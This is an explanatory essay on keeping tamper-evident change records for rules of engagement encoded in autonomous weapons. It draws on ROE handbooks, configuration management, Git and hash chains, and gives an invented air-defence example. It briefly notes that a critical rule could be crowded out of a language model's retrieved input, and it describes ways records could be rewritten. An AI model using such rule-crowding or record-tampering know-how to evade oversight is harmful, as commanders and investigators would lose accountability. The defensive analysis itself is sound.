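# Audit Trails and Readable Change Records for Encoded Engagement Rules

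## What encoded engagement rules are and how they can change unnoticed

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that say when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Soldiers learn them in training and often carry a summary on a pocket card. Some weapons apply similar limits automatically. For example, a gun might fire only at objects inside a set area, or a drone might search only for vehicles that match a stored profile. *Encoded engagement rules* are engagement rules and limits in a form that a weapon or its control software applies directly. They take the form of files, thresholds and databases, and a person with access can edit them as easily as any other software setting.

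Weapons of this kind are older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Phalanx, a US Navy gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980 and detects targets, evaluates threats and fires without operator input. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) notes that such systems have mostly been used against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians, and he expects machine learning to widen the range of targets and surroundings. He reports that, as usually understood, people set a target profile beforehand and the weapon matches its sensor data against it, rather than defining its own class of targets. The profile directs the weapon much as an order directs a soldier, so whoever edits the profile is in effect changing the order.

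### Standing rules, supplements and numbered messages

The United States has permanent Standing Rules of Engagement, approved by the Secretary of Defense. The edition in force in 2020 dated from June 2005 and much of it is SECRET, so outsiders depend on public extracts and the account by US Army lawyers in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020). Commanders add supplemental measures for a particular theatre or operation. Those that need approval from the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of US forces across a region) generally permit something otherwise off limits. Lower commanders can adopt other measures on their own authority, but only restrictive ones. A task force commander might, for example, limit artillery fire at targets that no observer can see, even though the headquarters above had not restricted it. None of these measures affects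 a commander's right to defend the unit.

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a menu of numbered rules from which any state can pick. In its sample order for a naval force, Rule 23 C permits warning shots to enforce a Security Council resolution. Many rules contain the word SPECIFY, which marks a blank for a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct. A senior commander can retain a rule, so that units may use it only with that commander's express approval.

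The Sanremo and US systems differ on what a commander may do when the rules don't cover an action. Under the Sanremo approach, a commander must generally assume that anything the rules leave out is unauthorised, except self-defence. Under the US approach, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic until somebody restricts it. Soldiers can tolerate some vagueness on this point, but software needs a definite outcome for cases no rule covers, and a single line of code may determine it.

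Commanders and higher headquarters change the rules by exchanging messages. In the format that Cole and colleagues set out, a commander requests a change by sending an ROE request (ROEREQ), which explains why the rule is necessary and what will happen without it. Higher headquarters replies with an authorisation or denial (ROEAUTH). The commander then passes the result to the force in an implementing message (ROEIMP), and may add further restrictions. Every message has a serial number and gives the reason, the new rules, the cancelled rules and the rules still in force, with room for remarks.

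In one worked example, a force is enforcing sanctions at sea. Its commander requests rule 20 D, which permits deadly force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, and rule 50 F, which permits entry into a neighbouring state's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. Headquarters grants 20 D but refuses 50 F because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing diplomacy. Anyone who later has the request and the reply can tell who asked for which rules and why, and who refused one of them.

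The sample authorisation also appears to contain a drafting error. Its opening paragraph authorises "Rule 20C", but the paragraph of new rules sets out 20 D. The two rules differ substantially, and the force already had 20 C, which permits deadly force to accomplish the mission. A careful reader can catch the error because the message prints the full text of each rule and responds to a request for 20 D. A number stored alone in a settings file has no accompanying text to reveal a similar mistake.

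Existing practice already leaves a paper record, but its purpose is to tell units which rules apply today. Cole and colleagues design each message so that commanders need keep only the latest one, which is convenient on a ship's bridge but would hinder an inquiry two years later. US combatant commands keep a fuller record, since their internal portals hold superseded and cancelled rules as well as current ones. Army lawyers also advise their colleagues to go back through the message traffic for ROE messages they may have missed, and serial numbers help them see which one is current. For the cards that soldiers carry, the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* advises printing an "as of" date, or changing the colour of the card and destroying the old ones. Checking a file inside a launcher is harder than checking the colour of a card.

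### From a written rule to a setting

Editing a threshold does not necessarily trigger any of this process. Army lawyers tell commanders to keep tactics and safety-related restrictions out of the ROE, and Cole and colleagues leave the tactical use of approved rules to the commander's judgement. That is sensible for orders that people have to remember under fire, but it leaves the status of a software threshold unclear, because a staff officer could reasonably call it a rule, a tactic or a technical adjustment. If the staff treat it as a technical adjustment, nobody drafts a request or gives a reason, and no lawyer reviews the change. US commanders must notify the Secretary of Defense when they further restrict rules that the Secretary approved. The public extracts don't make clear whether that duty covers raising a detection threshold, which can have much the same effect.

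Sari describes target selection in NATO doctrine as a series of filters: political leaders decide which sets of targets may enter the process, staff develop candidates and validate them, including against the ROE, and the people who carry out the attack confirm the target's identity before they fire. When a weapon does the final matching, software becomes one of the last filters. An edit to that software can undo people's earlier decisions without anyone reconsidering them. A commander who finds a rule unclear must ask for clarification at once, but software runs with the value it has.

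Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, simulated a military checkpoint where a language model directed drones and ground robots. They stored thirty rules in a file written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Ten are rules of engagement, numbered ROE-01 to ROE-10, each with a priority. ROE-01, marked critical, forbids lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. The file gives no figure for how much evidence counts as confirmation. This gap corresponds to a SPECIFY blank in the Sanremo handbook, but here the language model fills it anew for each case.

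A rule can be in the file and still have no influence. For each command, the software scores all the rules by how closely their wording resembles the command and gives the language model only the top three. In the worked example, when an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, the model receives an inspection procedure, ROE-02 (identify before escalating) and ROE-07, but not ROE-01. Somebody could therefore push a critical rule out of the model's input without editing it, by adding rules whose wording is closer to the usual commands.

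ROE-07 shows that a rule can also change while its identifier stays the same. In the full rule list, it bars assets from restricted zones unless there is a verified threat. In the simplified prompt that Solanki and colleagues print, it instructs assets to protect the access points of restricted zones. This may only be careless abridgement in a research paper, but a reviewer who checked only the identifiers would have missed that a prohibition had become a task. Solanki and colleagues name corruption of the rule base as a risk and leave checks on its integrity to future work.

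Vestner (2024) proposes in *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* that states use rules of engagement (ROE) to regulate military AI, including human control over it, partly because ROE are concrete yet flexible. If states do this, their staffs will have more written rules to translate into settings, and flexible rules tend to change often.

### An invented battery

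In an invented example, a battery of guns defends an air base and may engage only uncrewed aircraft. A classifier, a program trained to sort sensor data into categories, scores each object in the sky from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles an uncrewed aircraft. Helicopters carrying the wounded use a medical flight corridor that crosses part of the defended zone. The battery's software checks its rules in order and stops at the first one that fits.

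| Position in list | Version 41 | Version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object in the medical flight corridor: hold fire | Score of at least 0.85 and inside a defended zone: ask the operator to confirm |
| 2 | Score of at least 0.90 and inside a defended zone: ask the operator to confirm | Object in the medical flight corridor: hold fire |
| 3 | Anything else: hold fire | Anything else: hold fire |

Version 41 is the baseline, meaning a configuration that the responsible people have approved and given an identifier. The configuration is everything that determines what a weapon will engage. Version 42 lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.85 and swaps the first two rules. The wording of the corridor rule stays the same.

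Suppose a medical helicopter flies down the corridor, inside the defended zone, and its odd angle leads the classifier to score it 0.87. Under version 41, the software applies the corridor rule first and the guns do not fire. Lowering only the threshold does not change this outcome, because the corridor rule still comes first. Swapping only the order does not change it either, because 0.87 is below the 0.90 threshold and the software moves on to the corridor rule. With both edits, the helicopter appears on the operator's screen as a candidate for engagement. Testing each edit separately against this helicopter would not have revealed the problem.

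Version 42 still requires human confirmation, which may well save the helicopter. But the operator now faces a prompt that version 41 would never have produced. In *Compliance by Design II* (2026), a Lieber Institute article on autonomy software for US combat aircraft, Gerald Mako warns of automation bias, the tendency of operators to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation. An operator who knows that the corridor has always been protected has some reason to believe the prompt.

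### The layers beneath the rule

A lawyer would ask to see the battery's rule file, but that file is only one of the layers that determine whether the guns fire.

The thresholds may be in the same file or elsewhere, such as in a maintenance menu. The order to the battery mentions uncrewed aircraft but contains no number. Somebody chose 0.90, presumably after weighing missed drones against false alarms, and that choice determines what "only uncrewed aircraft" means in practice.

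Reference data covers the coordinates of the defended zone and the corridor, and any list of friendly aircraft. A wrong digit in one coordinate moves the corridor away from the helicopters, even though the corridor rule still works correctly.

The trained model is harder to inspect. A score of 0.90 has no fixed meaning outside the classifier that produced it. If engineers retrain the classifier on new images, the helicopter that used to score 0.87 might score 0.93, even though version 41's rule file and thresholds had not changed. The checkpoint simulation gives a rough idea of how much the model can matter. Solanki and colleagues ran four language models on the same rule file and the same ten commands. In the category that tested policy limits, three models succeeded every time and the fourth, Qwen-2.5-7B, never did. Ten commands is a small test, and each model judged its own run under a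 different prompt, so the gap may partly reflect poor judging.

The rules depend on ordinary software that reads them, combines the sensor data and drives the guns. The battery stops at the first rule that fits because its programmers wrote the software that way. A later release that applied the *last* matching rule would change the effect of version 41 without anyone opening the file. Mako argues that in modern combat aircraft the software layer determines whether a system's behaviour is predictable enough for legal review, and this layer now changes quickly. During a three-hour demonstration in April 2026, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched in mid-flight between autonomy programs from two other companies and then returned to Northrop's own. The engineers intended these switches as a test of interchangeable parts, but the demonstration also shows that an aircraft can run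 several programs in a single flight.

### Silent edits

A *silent edit* is a change to what a weapon may engage that the responsible commander or lawyer does not know about. Even an edit that an engineer has carefully documented is silent for a battery commander who never opens the maintenance system holding the note. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the applicable ROE. They can hardly do so when the settings have drifted from the rules without their knowledge.

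A silent edit can happen in four ways, each of which could produce at least one of the two changes in version 42.

- A malicious insider, or an intruder in the network, wants the battery to shoot at a medical flight, or wants the scandal that would follow.
- A technician takes an unauthorised shortcut. Small drones got through on two nights running, so the technician drops the threshold to 0.85 at three in the morning, means to put it back, and goes off shift.
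- Someone makes an honest mistake, typing 0.85 for 0.95 after an order to *tighten* the rule.
- The change is a side effect of another update. A new version of the editing tool sorts rules by name whenever a user saves the file, and a user who came in to correct a spelling saves it.

In the last two cases, people asked whether they had loosened the engagement rules would sincerely say no. The routes also call for different defences. A second person's approval should catch the typing error and might deter the technician, but it would miss the sorting tool's change if the approver checks only the line with the corrected spelling. An intruder with enough access can also tamper with the record of the edit, so it matters that logs reveal tampering.

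According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the first version of Directive 3000.09 listed human error, coding errors, enemy cyber attack and infiltration among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive's list is close to the one here, but its main omission is the deliberate shortcut. It identifies risks to guard against and doesn't show how often any of them happens.

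Very little about current practice is public. Cole and colleagues report that almost all their reviewers believed real ROE must stay classified, and that the rules for actual operations generally carry the same classification as the operation plan. Outsiders can read mostly teaching material, such as the Sanremo handbook and the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, plus extracts from standing rules, policy documents and research prototypes. None of these sources show whether a given armed force logs edits to a weapon's thresholds, who reads the log, or whether unnoticed edits have ever changed an engagement. Some forces may log and review edits well without disclosing it.

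### Change records and engagement logs

If the battery fires on the helicopter, investigators will want two kinds of record, which engineers often keep in different places and for different reasons.

An *engagement log* is the weapon's own record of what it detected, decided and did. It might show that at 02:14 an object inside the defended zone scored 0.87, that the software offered it for engagement, that the operator confirmed after four seconds and that the guns fired. The log would not show that the system would have left the same object alone a week earlier. Read alone, it looks like the record of a system working as designed, because the score was above the threshold and a human approved the engagement.

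A *change record* is an entry that describes a change and says who made it, when, why and on whose authority. It would show that the threshold went from 0.90 to 0.85 and that the two rules swapped positions. It can't show whether this battery had loaded version 42 by 02:14, or whether the edit changed what happened to this helicopter. If the logged score is 0.95 instead, the lower threshold doesn't help explain what happened, and the swapped rules are enough to explain it.

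Developers seem more inclined to keep engagement logs than change records. The logging that Solanki and colleagues describe covers prompts, actions, acknowledgements and telemetry, but they don't mention a history of the rule file. Mako lists simulation logs, hardware test results and flight data as the evidence that modular aircraft software yields for legal reviewers, and adds that frequent over-the-air updates make it harder to keep auditable records current. Flight data describes how some version behaved, but a reviewer still has to find out which one. An *audit trail* consists of change records and engagement logs kept so that a third party can follow events from order to effect. For the battery, that means at least writing the version number into every engagement entry.

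## Deciding what the change record must cover

A change record can expose a silent edit only if it covers the item edited. The battery's rule file, thresholds, reference data, model and software may each have a different owner, and one owner's log won't record the others' changes. Armed forces already track many parts at once with *configuration management*, which aims to keep a product consistent with its approved requirements and design while people repair, upgrade and replace its components. Duncan and Lager (2014) suggest in *Configuration Management Best Practices* that its first user in American arms production may have been Eli Whitney, who set out in 1798 to make Army muskets from interchangeable parts. Configuration management still focuses mainly on whether parts fit and work together, so it needs some additions before it can track what a weapon may shoot at.

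### Configuration management, step by step

The American texts on the subject are mostly advice. The US Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001) tells contractors that they needn't comply if somebody cites it as a requirement. The newer edition, *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020), is also for guidance only. The department cancelled two military standards in 2000 and adopted an industry standard, EIA-649, as its guiding document. The current version, *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), is published by SAE, an engineering standards body, and binds a supplier when a buyer writes it into a contract. A companion document, SAE's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, supplies contract terms for hardware and software, which the buyer tailors before use. What a weapon's maker has to record therefore depends heavily on its contract,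 which outsiders rarely see. Government programme managers had a firmer duty, since the Pentagon's 2013 acquisition instruction, as Duncan and Lager quote it, required them to keep an audit trail of design decisions and modifications.

The work starts with a plan that assigns responsibilities, including those of subcontractors. Managers then choose the *configuration items*, which each get an identifier and can be changed only through the change process. For software, Duncan and Lager recommend including requirements, design, code and tests, plus whatever people need to create, test, operate and maintain the product, such as the compiler and any material that vendors or the government supply. For the battery, this would include the classifier, the corridor coordinates and the editing tool that sorts rules by name.

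Each item needs a reliable identifier. The Department of Defense advises assigning a new part number whenever a modified part is no longer interchangeable with the old one. For software, it advises a name and version number that the user can display on command. A label on the equipment is a poor substitute, because the marking on a reprogrammable chip stays the same when somebody loads new software.

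Managers next establish a baseline. For version 41, this would be a list of every item and its version, which the responsible people approve as a set. The Department of Defense also warns officials against asking a contractor to relabel a much-revised document as a first edition, because this can lose history that later becomes important. Restarting the battery's numbering at version 1 when it moves to a new base can lose history in the same way.

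A change control board then approves or rejects proposed changes. Duncan and Lager list cost, schedule, testing effort, warranties, training equipment and effects on performance among the factors the board might weigh, but they don't list law. A board of engineers could see that a new classifier detects more drones and approve it without considering what else it now detects.

Some changes may never come before a military board. A contractor must wait for government approval before releasing a "class I" change to a document that the government has approved. (*Change Control*, a US Air Force process guide, notes that newer texts call these changes "major".) But acquisition reforms in the 1990s limited government control, in most cases, to performance requirements and left the design to the contractor. If the battery's contract specifies only how many small drones it must detect and at what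 range, the contractor may be able to retrain the classifier without government approval, as long as it still meets that requirement. The battery commander could then receive a changed classifier without being told, even though everyone had followed the process.

The next task, *status accounting*, is to keep and report the current state of each item. The Department of Defense wants release records to list every revision with its date and the number of the document that caused it, and to let a reader find which major changes apply to a unit with a given serial number. Duncan and Lager think these data should ideally be a by-product of the systems people already use to do the work. This is sensible, since people skip forms they have to fill in twice.

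The last step is audit. A functional audit compares test results with the requirements, and a physical audit compares the product with its design documents. Managers should also periodically check systems in service against their baseline.

### The fields of a change record

A release record of this kind holds most of what an investigator needs to identify a part. It has no fields for a legal opinion or an expiry time because a replacement gearbox rarely has them, but an edit to encoded engagement rules often has both. A completed record for version 42 might look like this.

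| Field | Question it answers | Entry for version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | What exactly changed? | (a) Threshold: 0.90 to 0.85. (b) Corridor rule: first to second place; confirmation rule: second to first |
| Author | Who made the edit, and with what? | Technician, personal login. The editing tool made (b) when the technician saved the file |
| Approver | Who accepted it? | Battery commander, for (a) only |
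| Authorising order | Which order permits it? | ROEIMP serial 014, which permits engagement of uncrewed aircraft and gives no score |
| Legal opinion | What did a lawyer conclude, and on what assumptions? | Opinion 7: no objection to (a) as long as the corridor rule comes first |
| Reason | Why did they want it? | (a) Small drones got through on two nights running. (b) None given |
| Start and expiry | When does it apply? | 4 May, 18:00 UTC, to 11 May, 18:00 UTC, then back to version 41 |
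| Units affected | Where does it apply? | Guns 1 to 4; the training simulator stays on version 41 |
| Hash of full configuration | Did anything else change? | Old a93d…5f20; new 7c1e…04b9 |

Anyone who reads both rows can see that the second edit contradicts the lawyer's condition. The contradiction is visible only if software fills in the first row by comparing the two versions, because the technician believes there was one change and would have typed only one. The empty reason for (b) is also informative. If the form had rejected blanks, the technician would probably have entered "routine update" instead.

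The author field needs a person's own login, because a shared maintenance account doesn't show who made the change. The lawyer and the approving commander need separate fields because the lawyer says whether a change is lawful on stated assumptions, and the commander decides to run it. The order field lets a reader check which values came from the order. Serial 014 gives no score, so the record has to show who approved the score of 0.85.

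A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and it changes if the data change. A single hash of the whole configuration shows that something differs but not what, so the record also needs a list of the parts with a hash for each. Signatures and chained hashes can protect the entry itself against later alteration.

### When the rule file stays the same

Suppose version 41's rule file has the same hash as last month because nobody has edited it, but the contractor retrains the classifier on new images. Engineers run the old and new models on 1,000 recorded tracks of objects that are not lawful targets, such as helicopters, light aircraft and birds. The old model scores 4 of the tracks above 0.90, and the new model scores 11 above that level.

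The error rate on these tracks rose from 0.4 per cent to 1.1 per cent after the classifier was retrained, because what a score of 0.90 means depends on the classifier that produces it. The rule file didn't change, so its log has no entry for this, and a lawyer who compared the files before and after could reasonably conclude that the rules were the same. By the interchangeability test for spare parts, the retrained classifier is a different part and should have a new number.

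The two totals don't show which tracks changed. If the 4 old tracks are among the 11, then 7 objects have newly crossed the threshold. If the new model scores those 4 correctly, all 11 are new. The difference affects how far engineers can generalise to next month's traffic. In the first case, seven tracks moved up and none moved down. If each move were a coin toss, a split that uneven would come up about once in 64 tries. In the second case, eleven moved up and four moved down, and a split at least that uneven would come up about once in eight or nine tries. The record should therefore identify the tracks as well as count them. A lawyer will also want to know what the objects are, since seven medical helicopters crossing the threshold would be a different problem from seven gulls crossing it.

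Some of the 11 that score above 0.90 may never appear as prompts on the operator's screen, because version 41 applies the corridor rule first. Engineers should run the recordings through the entire configuration and log the outcomes along with the scores. They might also find a higher threshold at which the new model lets through only 4 of the 1,000 but misses more drones. Raising the threshold would then change the file in order to keep the weapon's behaviour roughly the same. Whether the file was edited therefore doesn't reliably show whether the effective rule has changed.

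A record of a new model should include the version number, the data that the engineers added, the recordings they tested on, and the results before and after the change. The test set has limits, because 1,000 tracks recorded in summer may contain few of the aircraft that fly in winter.

Reference data are easier to compare than models but change more often. If someone moves a corner of the corridor, the record should give the old and new coordinates, since an entry of "corridor updated" would hide a wrong digit. A list of friendly aircraft that refreshes every ten minutes produces 144 new versions a day, too many for a commander to approve individually. The board should instead approve the feed's source, its format and the limits on what an update may do, and the software should store a copy of every list it loads. An update outside those limits, such as one that deletes half the friendly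 aircraft, would need a person's approval.

### Temporary overrides

A technician who lowers the threshold at three in the morning and intends to restore it later is making a temporary override. Forces need overrides, and if a rule requires a board meeting first, people will work around the log. Software can immediately record the old and new values, the login, the time and the units, and people can add the reason and the approval in the morning. If the override has an expiry time, the technician doesn't have to remember to restore the threshold.

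*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes machine-readable rules that accompany a deployed AI system. Every exception to a rule includes the approver's identifier, a justification and a fixed duration. In an example about a medical triage assistant, an exception for remote clinics lasts 12 hours and needs evidence that two people approved it.

When a tightened rule expires automatically, the weapon becomes more permissive without anyone deciding that it should. Letting a loosened rule expire makes the weapon more cautious, which is usually what people want. If a commander raises the threshold to 0.95 for a day because a refugee flight is due, and the flight is late, the override should hold until somebody lifts it.

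The second problem is overlapping overrides. Suppose the baseline is 0.90, one officer sets 0.85 until 06:00, and an hour later another sets 0.95 until 08:00. At 06:00 the software might restore the baseline and cancel the second officer's order two hours early. Or it might keep 0.95 until 08:00 and then restore the previous value, 0.85, which expired at 06:00. The record needs to name the baseline to which each override returns, and the software has to calculate the value in force from all the overrides that are still active.

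### The Pentagon's 2026 instruction

The Pentagon tightened its rules on software records on 8 September 2026, when an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software" and include that record in an evidence package, alongside something like a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components). A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, and developers remain fully accountable for code written by AI tools. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, adds that scripts and automated tests written by AI must go through much the same review as code written by people.

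These duties bind the department's own software teams, which the configuration management handbooks do not, but they fit engagement rules only loosely. Records of models "used to generate or test software" would identify the coding assistant that wrote the battery's rule-sorting function. It is less clear whether they would identify the classifier inside the battery, though the instruction's stated purpose includes tracing AI-driven components. The review duty depends on who or what made the change, so it wouldn't apply to a technician who types 0.85 by hand. Neither press account mentions an authorising order or a lawyer, and the human reviewer could be another programmer.

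Harper reports that Pentagon components must also monitor performance benchmarks continuously while an AI capability is in operation, which might have caught the retrained classifier. This monitoring helps only if the benchmark includes objects the battery should ignore. If the benchmark consists entirely of drones, the new model may look like an improvement.

The instruction also encourages teams to share code across the department. According to MeriTalk, they must first remove sensitive data from the commit history, the record of past edits to the code. That is reasonable for shared code, and some classified and military work is exempt. But it is a reason not to use a code repository as the only change record, since policy may require someone to remove data from it.

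### Two proposals

Mavračić's Policy Cards are close to a ready-made format for encoded rules. A card is a structured text file in which each rule gives a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. Each card has a version number and an owner, and can include validity dates. Validation software rejects cards with missing sections or impossible dates, and a registry stores each approved version with its hash. In a short defence example, a card for an assistant that plans drone missions for a coalition forbids autonomous use of force and requires escalation before the assistant designates a target.

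Mavračić argues that version numbers and automatic validation prevent silent drift. They can prevent drift between the approved card and the installed one, but they would not detect the retrained classifier, because the hash covers the card and a reference to the model is optional. He observes that two systems built on the same model will behave differently under different cards. Two systems with the same card will also behave differently if they are built on different models. His triage example logs the model version with each event, which would at least let investigators date the retraining. The card has sections for applicable law and for the rules on amending the card, but no dedicated field for the order or legal opinion behind a particular edit, so a force would have to add one.

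The second proposal covers the model itself. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which an organisation registers each AI system against an identified legal person. Rules become signed legal documents with executable clauses, and a "legal interlock" outside the model allows, denies or escalates each action. In defence, these documents would include rules of engagement and mission plans. The paper lists retraining after legal review as a separate risk. The register would record whether a model's state is fixed, versioned or attested, and periodic checks would compare the system with that record. An unauthorised learning update could end the system's authority to act.

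This does not close the gap that Policy Cards leave in the example, because the contractor had permission to retrain. An authorised update passes the check, and the interlock still applies the 0.90 rule, but to scores from the new model. The change from 4 to 11 would be caught only if authorisation required a replay of recorded tracks. Withdrawing a system's authority is also a drastic step when an air-defence battery is under attack, and its commander might prefer to fall back to the last approved model.

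The architecture is also largely untested. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list a formal threat model and empirical validation among the open questions. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone.

### How long to keep records, and how much to log

The Department of Defense advises keeping superseded requirements in the release records at least until no unit has the old configuration, after which they "may be retained as historical information". That works for spare parts, but it would let someone in the battery delete version 41 once the last gun has version 42, even though an inquiry into a shot fired under version 41 might open a year later.

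In Mavračić's commercial examples, a bank's payment assistant keeps its logs for 90 days and the triage assistant keeps them for 365. His validator requires logs to be kept for at least one day and at least as long as the interval between reviews, so a card with daily reviews could pass while allowing logs to be deleted daily. But war crimes within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction have no statute of limitations under Article 29 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the court. It is therefore hard to name a date after which a weapon's change record is safe to destroy, and the sensible default is to keep it permanently.

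Storing the change records permanently costs little. If the battery makes 20 changes a day and each entry takes 5 kilobytes, a year of entries comes to less than 40 megabytes. A 500-megabyte classifier that engineers retrain monthly adds 6 gigabytes a year, and raw sensor recordings at 10 megabytes a second would add about 315 terabytes. These figures are illustrative, but sensor data probably accounts for nearly all of the storage cost. A force could keep that data in full around engagements and near misses and only sample the rest. It should keep every model that was ever in service, because engineers can use a hash to verify a stored copy but not to rebuild a lost model.

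People's attention is the scarcer resource. SAE recommends a process in proportion to the product's complexity, intended use and value, which supports logging by risk. If staff must write a justification for each of 144 daily refreshes of the friendly list, they will paste in the same sentence every time, and the justification that matters will look like the rest. But logging by risk requires people to judge a change's risk before they know its effect. The edit that moved the corridor rule began as a spelling correction, which any sensible scheme would put in the lowest category. It is better to have software log every change and compute what it affects, and to require a legal opinion and board review only for changes that alter which objects the weapon would engage.

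A complete record is also a security risk. An enemy who stole the battery's record would learn that a drone scoring 0.84 gets through, and could design one that does. Forces already classify their rules of engagement, and the records need at least the same protection for as long as they exist. The contractor may also hold much of the material, since it trained the models and controls the detailed design. The contract should require the contractor to hand over the records, old models and compilers when the work ends, while it still has people who know where they are.

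## Making the record hard to alter or delete

The hash in version 42's record protects the configuration, but nothing yet protects the record itself. After an incident, an officer who regrets approving the lower threshold could delete the approval from the record. Engineers can't prevent this on a computer that somebody else administers, but they can make the edit leave a mismatch that others can find. The techniques below come from civilian computing, where some of them are used at very large scale.

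### Version control with Git

Many software teams keep their change history in Git, a free program that stores successive versions of a set of files. Each saved version is a *commit*. To make one, Git hashes the contents of every file, lists the file names beside those hashes, and hashes the list. According to Git's manual, the commit holds the list's hash, the author, the time, a message and the hash of the commit before it. Git then hashes the commit and uses the result as its name.

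The battery could keep its configuration this way, with one commit for version 41 and the next for version 42. Changing anything in version 41 would change its hash, and therefore the hashes of version 42 and every later version. A commander who copied the latest hash into a notebook could check the whole history against it years later.

Git comes with tools for rewriting history. The manual's chapter *Rewriting History* shows how to reorder commits, delete them, and replace an author's email address throughout a project with a short script. These tools have legitimate uses, such as removing a password that somebody saved by mistake. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) describes a new one-line command that deletes a chosen commit and rebuilds the later ones without it. The later commits all get new hashes, so anyone who kept one of their old hashes can detect the deletion. Someone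 who has only the rewritten copy sees a complete and consistent history with no sign of the edit. A server can refuse rewritten histories, but its administrator controls that setting.

In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) found alterations in 1.22 million of 111 million public repositories (stored project histories), or about 1.1 per cent. They compared copies kept by Software Heritage, an outside archive that revisits public code, and counted an alteration whenever a commit in one copy was missing from a later one. The true figure is probably higher, because the archive misses commits added and removed between two visits.

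Much of this rewriting is harmless tidying, and over a third of the alterations were to branches that hold proposed changes. But some of it would be serious in a weapon's record. In about 1.16 million altered commits, the files stayed identical and only details such as the author, date or message changed. Some projects also changed their licence retroactively, so that newcomers would think the present terms had always applied.

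### What a signature proves

The author field of an ordinary commit is text from a settings file, so anyone can save a change under a colleague's name. According to *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma, 2025), signing is the only defence against this on GitHub, a large site for hosting Git projects. A person computes a *digital signature* from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

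A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the secret key signed exactly this commit, including the hash of its predecessor. It doesn't show that the key's owner was the one who signed, that the signer read the change, that the date is right, or that the signer was entitled to make the change. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022), a paper about a system for distributing software, makes this last point about the "verified" badge that hosting sites display beside signed commits. It also notes that the site itself signs any change made through its web pages. On such a site, a valid signature from someone with no authority over the engagement rules would earn the same badge as one from the battery commander.

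Signatures limit what an administrator can alter. If he changes version 41, its hash no longer matches the one stored in version 42, and he can't sign a corrected version 42 without the commander's key. But he can delete version 42 and everything after it without invalidating any of the remaining signatures.

Git's hash function is also out of date. By default Git uses SHA-1, and Git's documentation lists practical attacks on it since 2015, including one from 2020 that takes about 2^63 operations. That is a lot of computation, but probably not too much for a state. An attacker could then prepare two files with the same hash, get the harmless one approved and install the other. Git 3.0 will use the stronger SHA-256 for new repositories, and GitLab reports that the developers plan to release it in spring 2027. A force starting a record today should choose SHA-256. Its hashes are 32 bytes long,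 the size assumed from here on.

### The hash chain

A log of change records can use the same idea in a simpler form. Suppose the battery's log has four entries: E1 approves version 41, E2 approves a new source for the list of friendly aircraft, E3 is the record for version 42, and E4 is the return to version 41 on 11 May. In a *hash chain*, software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash. If H is the hash function, then

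- h1 = H(E1)
- h2 = H(E2, h1)
- h3 = H(E3, h2)
- h4 = H(E4, h3)

If the officer removes the approver's name from E3, h3 changes and so does h4. An officer who also controls the computer can recalculate both in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. The chain therefore protects the record only when somebody else holds a copy of the original h4.

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service that certifies when a document existed. The service links the hashes of documents from many customers, so each customer's certificate depends on other people's documents, and nobody can feasibly back-date a document, even with the service's help. Customers don't have to reveal their documents, since the service handles only hashes. An army could link the change records of all its batteries into one chain in the same way. To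 alter E3, the keeper would then have to change hashes that other batteries already hold.

An enemy can also capture a weapon with its log inside. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries written before capture. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, runs the key through a one-way function to get the key for the next entry, and erases the old key. An attacker who seizes the weapon after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. He can't run the function backwards to recover the earlier keys, so he can't change an earlier entry without detection. Headquarters has the first key and can compute the rest to check the log.

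This means that headquarters could also forge the log. Later versions use digital signatures, which people can check without holding a secret. A second limit is that the method works only if the computer is trustworthy when it writes the entries, as Kelsey mentioned in a mailing list message that Travis H. (2006) answered in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

### The Merkle tree

To check one entry against the end of a chain, an investigator needs the hashes of all the entries after it. A *Merkle tree* removes most of that work by hashing entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one hash remains. For the battery's four entries it looks like this:

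```
                 R = H(P, Q)
               /             \
       P = H(a, b)         Q = H(c, d)
       /        \          /        \
  a = H(E1) b = H(E2)  c = H(E3) d = H(E4)
```

The top hash, R, is the *root*. It depends on every entry, because a change to E3 alters c, then Q, then R.

Suppose an investigator already has R and wants to know whether E3 is in the log. The keeper gives her E3 and two hashes, d and P. She hashes E3 to get c, combines c with d to get Q, and combines P with Q. If the result equals R, the log contains E3 in exactly that form. She never sees the other three entries, which helps if she has clearance only for E3.

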